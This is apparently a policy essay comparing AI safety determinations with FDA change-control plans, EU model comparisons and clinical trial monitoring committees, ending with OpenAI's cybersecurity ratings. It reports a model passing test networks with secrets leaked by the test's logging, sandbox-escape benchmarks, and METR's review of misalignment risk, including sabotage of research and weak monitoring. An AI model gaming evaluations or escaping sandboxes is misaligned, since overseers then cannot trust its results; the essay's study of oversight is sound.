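The FDA's 2019 proposal has become an established procedure. The agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a maker include a plan in its application to market an AI-enabled device. The plan sets out the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. After the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The underlying law, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance*, requires a change to be consistent with the approved plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still need a new submission.

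The guidance is not binding, and makers can propose other approaches. An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the testing and update methods into four parts: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) explains that makers evaluate performance against preset acceptance criteria and should state in the plan where they will get their training, tuning and test data.

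Whether such a plan prevents bio-creep depends on how the maker writes the criteria. "Sensitivity of at least 87%" holds every version to the same standard, but "within 3 points of the current version" allows the same decline that Reset did, even though the maker chose the criterion in advance and the FDA reviewed it.

An AI company could use a similar plan for routine updates, such as changes to a model's tone or speed, and exclude any newly trained base model. Outside review would be the most valuable part to copy. The FDA examines the plan before anyone has results to defend, whereas an AI company usually writes its own policy and then decides whether a model meets it.

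According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator treats retraining on new data as a minor change, which the maker can handle itself, unless performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Because the comparison is with the last registered version, a series of small changes that adds up to a significant difference still needs the regulator's review. But unless the regulator also requires a large enough test, a maker can keep a substantial change classed as minor by testing it on few patients.

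### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies reduce some of their duties by comparing models. The Code is voluntary, but it gives signatories a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

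That chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a company to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a given risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
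- The company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

Such a model does not need independent external evaluation before release. The company also does not have to update its safety report every six months or publish a summary of it. It must still assess the model's risks, but it can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate.

A strict reading of the benchmark condition would exclude almost every model. If two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one scored higher on none of them would be only about 0.1%, ignoring ties. Reducing the margin of error on the difference between their scores to 1 point would take about 12,000 tasks per model at a 20% success rate, or fewer if both models attempted the same tasks. Companies will have to rely on the allowance for minor increases, which could let capability drift upward over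 successive versions.

The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or one that has since completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. It does not have to be the first model or the latest. The company must also know enough about the reference and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

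Suppose a company fully assesses model A, then treats the slightly more capable B as similarly safe. If B's reduced assessment counts as complete, B can become the reference for the next model, C, and small increases in capability can accumulate as they did under Reset. Otherwise, the company has to compare C with A or another fully assessed model. The wording favours this stricter reading, because the chapter describes the full assessment as including the steps that a similarly safe model may skip. The AI Office could settle this by saying that a model cleared by comparison cannot serve as a reference.

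If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the chapter also gives the company six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. This stops later models from relying forever on one bad clearance, but at the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, a company could release many more models in those six months.

For full assessments, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company that found it had repeatedly underestimated its models would therefore have a reason to widen its margin. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and testers must match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists adequate sample sizes and statistical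 power as examples of ways to show validity. The Code does not set an error rate, a size for the margin or a limit on errors over a series of models.

### Anthropic's comparison with models already analysed

Anthropic carries out a new analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The reference for comparison changes only when the company completes an analysis. Suppose it has analysed a model that scored 10% and treats a rise of 8 points as significant. Releases scoring 13% and 16% would not trigger a new analysis, but one scoring 19% would, even though it is only 3 points above the previous release. The company would then judge that model against the threshold itself, so the comparison limits how far capability can drift between analyses and does not have to establish safety alone.

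This works only if "already analysed" excludes models that the company only compared with an earlier one. It also depends on what counts as a significant change, and the 8 points used here are invented. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic could still name the reference model in each release document and report the total change since that model's analysis, which would let outsiders see small changes adding up.

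## Who sees the data and who decides: trial monitoring committees and AI companies

Error budgets, stopping boundaries and fixed references work only if someone applies them when the result is unwelcome. An AI company usually runs the tests, interprets them and decides whether to release the model. Large clinical trials separate these jobs. An independent monitoring committee, made up mostly of doctors and statisticians, sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running and advises whether to stop it. The sponsor, which pays for the trial, normally does not see those results until the end.

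### A trial of drugs that doctors already trusted

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress those beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed such drugs believing they would prevent deaths. Some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo instead. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute nevertheless began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987. Each patient first took a drug openly. Only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

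This design favoured the drugs, because it left out patients for whom they did not work. Before seeing any data, the committee asked for a boundary for harm as well as one for benefit. At first it compared the two groups under coded labels. By September 1988 one group had more deaths, but the numbers were small and the committee did not break the code. The gap kept growing, and in spring 1989 the committee learned that the extra deaths were among patients taking the drugs.

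By 30 March 1989, after an average of ten months of follow-up, 33 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, a single analysis would find a split at least this unfavourable to them in about one trial in 7,000. Deaths from all causes were 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. In April the committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute did so.

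The trial of moricizine continued because the data showed no such harm. But only about 270 patients had entered the comparison with placebo, too few to rule out a serious danger. The institute stopped the follow-up trial in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The committee had been right to treat moricizine as an open question in 1989, and an AI company would be wrong to record a model as cleared on equally thin evidence.

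### How a committee works

The FDA's 2006 guidance describes good practice for these committees. The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter, ideally before the trial begins and at the latest before anyone sees interim results. The charter states who sits on the committee, when it meets, what data it will see and which statistical boundaries it will use. Members should have no significant financial stake in the product. The FDA also warns about intellectual stakes, since a researcher who has spent years promoting a treatment may find it hard to judge it fairly.

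A statistician independent of the sponsor prepares the interim results for the committee. The sponsor does not see these results because people who know how a trial is going may change whom they enrol, how they classify doubtful events or how they plan to analyse the data. Committees therefore usually divide their meetings. The sponsor can attend an open session about enrolment and data quality but leaves before the committee discusses results by treatment group.

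The committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the decision. The boundaries are also advisory, so the committee in the beta-blocker trial still debated what to do after the result crossed its boundary. But a sponsor that rejects the committee's advice takes a considerable risk, because the FDA will later examine the trial before deciding whether to approve the drug.

In February 2024 the FDA published a draft revision of the guidance that keeps these principles and covers newer practices, such as using one committee to oversee several trials in a development programme. This arrangement is closer to what an AI company needs, because a committee that followed a whole series of models could compare the newest with the first and would know how much of the error budget earlier releases had used.

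Committees can fail even when they follow the formal procedure. In November 1999 the committee for a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 of about 4,000 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 in a similar group taking naproxen. Naproxen may have protected the heart, which would have explained the difference, and the committee let the trial continue. In 2006 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the chair's household had owned shares in Merck, the maker of Vioxx. This made the decision much harder to defend, whether or not the shares had affected it.

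Sponsors usually choose and pay the committee's members, and outsiders rarely see its reasoning while a trial is running. Coded labels for the treatment groups can also delay a warning, as they may have done in the arrhythmia trial. Many statisticians therefore argue that the committee should always know which group is which, even though nobody else should.

An independent committee can restrain a sponsor even after the trial. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large trial. The monitoring committee told the company and US health officials that the figure was based on outdated data. The officials made the committee's concern public, and within days AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%. The correction was small, but AstraZeneca would probably not have made it so quickly if the committee could have complained only to the company.

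### Who decides at the AI companies

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

| Question | Drug trial following the FDA's guidance | Anthropic's policy of July 2026 |
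|---|---|---|
| Who analyses the results? | A statistician independent of the sponsor | Anthropic's own experts, who also draft the risk report |
| Who sees them before the decision? | The committee, while the sponsor stays blinded | Staff and executives, and usually some trusted outsiders |
| What do they agree beforehand? | A charter, including the main analyses and boundaries | Thresholds in words, without a detailed list of decisive tests |
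| Who decides? | The sponsor, on the committee's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must approve? | The FDA, before the drug goes on sale | Usually nobody |

The policy makes one exception to the last row. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Otherwise, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

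Outside review is compulsory only if both Anthropic has concluded that the model in a risk report is past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the conclusion. The first condition is a serious weakness, because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the review that might have caught the mistake is not compulsory. The trust can request a review in any case, so its power protects better against this error than the compulsory rule does.

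The rules for reviewers are stricter. The trust must approve them, and neither the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and may publish criticism as long as they do not disclose confidential information. They have up to 30 days to comment, but the policy does not require the executives to wait for their comments. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review, which checks whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

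OpenAI has more formal layers of oversight. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a board safety committee oversees the internal advisory group and the leadership's decisions, and it can delay a release. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, response plans go to internal councils, including one on the safety of advanced AI. These bodies can challenge a product team, but the members of the advisory group and the councils work for the companies they oversee. OpenAI's board committee is the closest to a trial monitoring committee, although its members owe duties to the company as well as to the public.

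None of the three companies has published a document equivalent to a trial charter. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored companies' policies between 8% and 34% against a set of risk management criteria. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 51%. Vague commitments make it hard to predict how a company will respond to a given result, so an outsider cannot easily tell afterwards whether it followed its own rules.

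### METR's October review

In October 2026 METR published an outside review of one such decision, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging the company's research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

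They also doubted that Anthropic's methods had the statistical power to detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods never raise a false alarm, and an outsider starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would detect a high risk 80% of the time, a reassuring report lowers that 20% to about 5%. If they would detect it 20% of the time, the same report lowers it only to about 17%. Nobody has measured the true detection rate, so the outsider cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

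METR's agreement therefore rested mostly on the argument that the model was not capable enough to do much harm, and such arguments weaken as models become more capable. METR had reached a similar position in May, when it accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. A yes-or-no determination would hide the reasons for agreement, since two reviewers can agree that the risk is low when one trusts the tests and the other only doubts that the model could do much harm.

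Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even an unused veto gives a company influence that no trial sponsor should have over its monitoring committee, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published.

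METR has also acknowledged low power in its own work. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A trial committee also relies on data that others collected, but its statistician does not work for the sponsor and can go back to the records.

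### Closer access under new terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

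That power mattered within weeks. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

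Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement cannot work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a building that also hosts such employees. METR disclosed these ties itself. Gyges adds that an accountant would usually have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

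The criticism that METR lacks authority is stronger than the criticism that it lacks independence. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers already exclude people with the closest personal ties, and a company could extend them to close friends. Trial monitoring committees also only give advice, but they have influence because a regulator backs them and the sponsor needs the regulator's approval. An embedded evaluator without a regulator has to rely on publicity, which is weaker when the company can remove the evidence.

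### What would an audit add?

Developers have generally presented outside testing as a supplement to their own. Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommended it "where appropriate", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Contracts with evaluators reflect this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators of GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval to publish work they had done before release. They could publish without approval only if they tested the released model independently, after OpenAI had made its determination.

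*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. To prevent companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, the paper recommends standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also recommends a government-backed body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

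They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they suggest as a near-term goal for leading companies, requires more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Conclusions would also lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major update. This would help prevent a company from applying an old clearance to a newer, more capable model.

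State laws now require some outside checking. California's SB 53 gives government bodies a role in verifying what companies disclose about how they manage risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

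An annual audit comes too late to prevent most false clearances. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, a company would publish about 35 safety documents between audits. But an auditor could do things that a review of a single model can't, such as counting how often the company repeated a test, checking whether it reported every run, and comparing its determinations with what people later found the models could do. This would produce an estimate of the company's real error rate, if auditors examine past determinations rather than just confirming that the paperwork exists.

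### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk in an identifiable company's models. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of a slightly wider group of 211 findings and took binding action in one case.

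The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific change and linked it to the finding, so unannounced fixes were excluded. Some companies may also have known of a problem before the outsider reported it. But the public cannot tell an unannounced fix from no fix. The formal duties the study recommends would address this by requiring companies to respond, fix the problem and let someone verify the result, as in other regulated industries.

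### Speed, secrecy, expertise and blinding

A trial's monitoring committee can decide quickly once the data arrive because it does much of its slow work beforehand, when it agrees on the charter and boundaries. The committee for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial reviewed the first efficacy results on 8 November 2020, and the company announced them the next day. Trials last for years, while AI companies release models in weeks. To keep pace, a standing committee for AI models could use one charter for many releases and meet as soon as a clearance test ended. Investigating weak elicitation would take longer than a day, so the committee would have to continue that work between releases.

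Secrecy is a harder problem because an AI company may never publish its evidence. Some evaluation results could help an attacker or a competitor, though monitoring committees show that outsiders can handle confidential data responsibly. But a trial sponsor keeps interim results secret only for a limited time, and researchers usually publish the main results when the trial ends. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that company claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She also argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the company.

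Cotra's argument applies less to thresholds whose test results can be counted. The arrhythmia committee could act on 33 events against 9 because everyone agreed on what a death was. A committee could similarly act on the number of successes on hacking tasks long before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Companies could therefore start with committees for cybersecurity and biology, and leave misalignment to the kind of open investigation Cotra recommends.

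Few people have the expertise to serve on a monitoring committee for AI, and many of them work for the companies or hope to. Access is also of limited use without skilled evaluators and repeatable tests, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in comments reported by EconoTimes. It would help if companies shared a committee. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one committee monitored vaccine trials for several companies that had US government support. A shared committee for AI could see whether two companies had failed to detect the same capability in the same way, although it would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.

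A company can recreate several benefits of blinding when it tests an AI model, even though staff use the model every day and there is no placebo group. It can mix transcripts from the new model with those from older ones, so graders do not know which model they are scoring. Analysts can decide which runs to exclude as faulty before they see whether the model succeeded. An independent statistician can hold the clearance tasks and the scores until testing ends. Executives deciding whether to extend the test will still have a strong impression of the model's abilities, but they will not know how close the test is to passing.

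## OpenAI's cybersecurity determinations, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its most capable models rose from below High to Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The company explained most of these ratings in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It repeated the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word in each document but kept changing the tests.

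OpenAI defines High and Critical cybersecurity capability in words, without numbers. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can turn previously unknown flaws into working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened systems have strong security protections). A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

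The ranges in brackets below are 95% intervals calculated from the published counts, as if each challenge or run were an independent trial.

| Date | Model | Main tests | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Hacking puzzles, simulated networks | 0 of 4 networks (0–60%) | Below High |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Hacking puzzles, simulated networks | 2 of 4 networks (7–93%) | Below High |
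| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Puzzles, CVE-Bench, networks | 6 of 8 networks (35–97%) | Below High |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Puzzles, CVE-Bench, networks | 8 of 11 networks (39–94%); CVE-Bench 87% | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Puzzles, CVE-Bench, networks | 12 of 15 networks (52–96%); CVE-Bench 90% | High, as a precaution |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sandbox Bench, FrontierCyber (both published later, with Astra's results) | 1 of 22 (0–23%); 34 of 226 (11–20%) | High |
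| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Preliminary internal tests | No scores | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Six benchmarks, expert-led tests, outside tests | ExploitBench 100%; Sandbox Bench 10 of 22 (24–68%); FrontierCyber 86 of 226 (32–45%) | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK government network test (published later) | 12 of 12 runs (74–100%) | Critical |

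OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group placed GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex below High but gave no cybersecurity scores. The counts for those two models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which used a new scoring method.

### From three tests to a rating

OpenAI based its tests for High on past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. From November 2025 the cards describe roughly this procedure:

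1. Run three benchmarks. The first is a set of professional-level puzzles in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string. CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications and measures consistency. The Cyber Range is a set of simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish.
2. Compare each result with a cut-off. OpenAI calls these "canary thresholds", and the cards do not give their values.
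3. Treat a result below any cut-off as evidence that the model is below High.
4. Give the results and any other evidence to the Safety Advisory Group for its recommendation.

OpenAI described passing all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because none of them includes the defences and monitoring of a well-protected network.

OpenAI had published only part of this rule before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The November card gave the three skills and the three benchmarks but not the cut-offs, so nobody outside the company can check whether the cut-offs stayed the same. The November and December cards also did not say how OpenAI would rate a model that passed all three benchmarks, so a reader in December could reasonably have expected either rating.

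Requiring a pass on every test limits false alarms but makes false clearances more likely. If a model with true High capability passed each test 90% of the time, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one of the three 27% of the time. The Safety Advisory Group could still catch the mistake using other evidence, but it would have to set aside the benchmark results.

### Opposite decisions on similar scores

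In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three cut-offs. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was at High, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex did equally well on the puzzles. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, they scored 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −6 to +12 points.

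If the cut-off lay halfway between the two scores, a model with a true success rate of 87% would pass by luck about 31% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 90% would fail about 32% of the time. Running the same challenges again could easily have reversed the order of the two models.

The simulated networks provide better evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the eleven networks from December's test, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also passed two of four new networks, while GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four. Earlier models had succeeded on one of the new networks only when testers gave them key information, which GPT-5.3-Codex did not need.

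The security company Irregular found a smaller change. GPT-5.3-Codex's average success rates in its tests were 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same measures. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

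GPT-5.3-Codex was probably more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's standard of evidence changed more than the models did. In December, OpenAI treated a model as below High unless it had demonstrated enough consistency, whereas in February it applied safeguards because it could not rule out High. If GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 90% could not rule out High, neither could GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%, so the February standard would probably have put the earlier model under the same safeguards. Yet in February OpenAI repeated that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High. If that was a false clearance, one extra test was unlikely to reveal it, because OpenAI had required proof that the model was High when it should have required proof that a model so close to the threshold was not.

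### What precaution does to the two errors

Treating doubtful cases as High replaces some false clearances with false alarms. Suppose 100 models pass all three benchmarks and 40 of them are at High. A company that waits for proof before adding safeguards could falsely clear up to 40 models. A company that treats all 100 as High falsely clears none, but it raises 60 false alarms. If a false clearance is five times as bad as a false alarm, waiting could do more than three times as much harm as precaution.

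The trade-off is even better when the safeguards are light. In February, logged-in users kept access to GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default, though OpenAI monitored their use. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity, and OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to a less capable model. These measures inconvenienced some security researchers but did not prevent the model's release.

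However, precaution protects only against errors in cases that the company recognises as doubtful. It does not recognise a case as doubtful when a model fails a benchmark because testers did not draw out its full ability. When Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had little time to experiment with the feature that let the model keep working on very long tasks. It found that the model was no better at hacking than GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse, whereas OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement. The Safety Advisory Group placed the model below High but advised OpenAI to make its tests harder and ensure that outside testers could draw out its models' full abilities.

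Precaution also makes errors harder to count. OpenAI never had to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex was at High, because safeguards were already in place and more capable models soon followed. By August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described previous models up to GPT-5.6 Sol simply as assessed at High. An auditor estimating the company's false-alarm rate should record the February decision as unresolved, since OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule out High.

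### How the tests changed

OpenAI's cards give three different results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the Cyber Range. In November it passed six of eight networks and partly completed another. In December it passed nine of eleven (82%), and OpenAI counted the partial result as a failure. In February it passed nine of fifteen (60%), because it failed all four new networks. OpenAI placed this model below High with a headline score of 82%, but treated another model with 80% as High. The scores are consistent with these decisions when all the models take the same fifteen tests, as they largely did in the February card.

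OpenAI also changed how it counted unexpected solutions. In December it gave GPT-5.2-Codex a pass for reaching its goal by a route the designers had not intended, and later closed that route. In February GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that the test's logging system had exposed and used them to get through two networks. OpenAI fixed the leak and retested the model, which then passed one network as intended and failed the other. If OpenAI had counted the original success, as it had in December, the model would have scored 13 of 15. Fixing the leak was sensible, but finding such leaks is also a skill that a real attacker would use.

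As models improved, some of these tests also became saturated, meaning that models got nearly everything right and the tests could no longer distinguish them from more capable ones. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench for this reason. None of the three benchmarks it used to judge GPT-5.3-Codex was among the six it used for Astra.

One of the six, ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in software that runs code inside web browsers, was itself saturated. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort setting. A perfect score is easier to reach because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete attack.

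The score may also reflect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test's questions or answers during training. In one case Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. A contaminated test overstates what a model can do against unfamiliar systems and could therefore cause a false alarm.

OpenAI responded by building a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra produced complete attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported before. It cannot have memorised those two, so they are better evidence than the perfect score. Twenty flaws are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that exploited ten would have a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%.

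OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench method after GPT-5.6 Sol's card, and the change raised scores slightly. It replaced the grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, because the public version sometimes misidentified a flaw's cause, which lowered scores. In the card's section on harmful requests, OpenAI warned readers not to compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier cards, since policies, graders and data change. The same caution applies to the cybersecurity scores. OpenAI partly solved the problem by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests alongside Astra.

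### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert advice. The company tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's activity as an agent. It published no scores. OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach in February, but this time it did so while the model was still in development.

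This time OpenAI also settled the question, confirming on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, that Astra was at Critical. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. A false alarm would have been more disruptive than in February because OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the company had a good reason to find out whether the precautions were necessary.

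The Astra card gives no cut-off for Critical in cybersecurity, although it does for biology. For one biology test, OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's best score was 0.40, so an outsider who disagrees with the threshold can still see that Astra fell below it. The cybersecurity decision depended on experts weighing many different results.

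Astra performed much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 10 of 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break out of restricted software environments, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.

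But a large improvement does not by itself put a model above the Critical threshold, which depends on success against hardened targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. With only seven challenges, a model that could solve 41% of similar ones might still plausibly fail them all.

OpenAI's experts obtained the most direct evidence by asking Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

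These two successes are better evidence than hundreds of benchmark scores that Astra can defeat a hardened system. They are weaker evidence that it can defeat "many" such systems, which the first route to Critical requires. OpenAI was still right to apply the strongest safeguards, because a model that can break into a current browser unaided could do great harm even if it failed against most other targets.

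### A later check by the UK's AI Security Institute

Outside tests published in December supported the Critical rating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had previously used The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, so a single attempt would probably have missed that ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, was the second to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

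The institute then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

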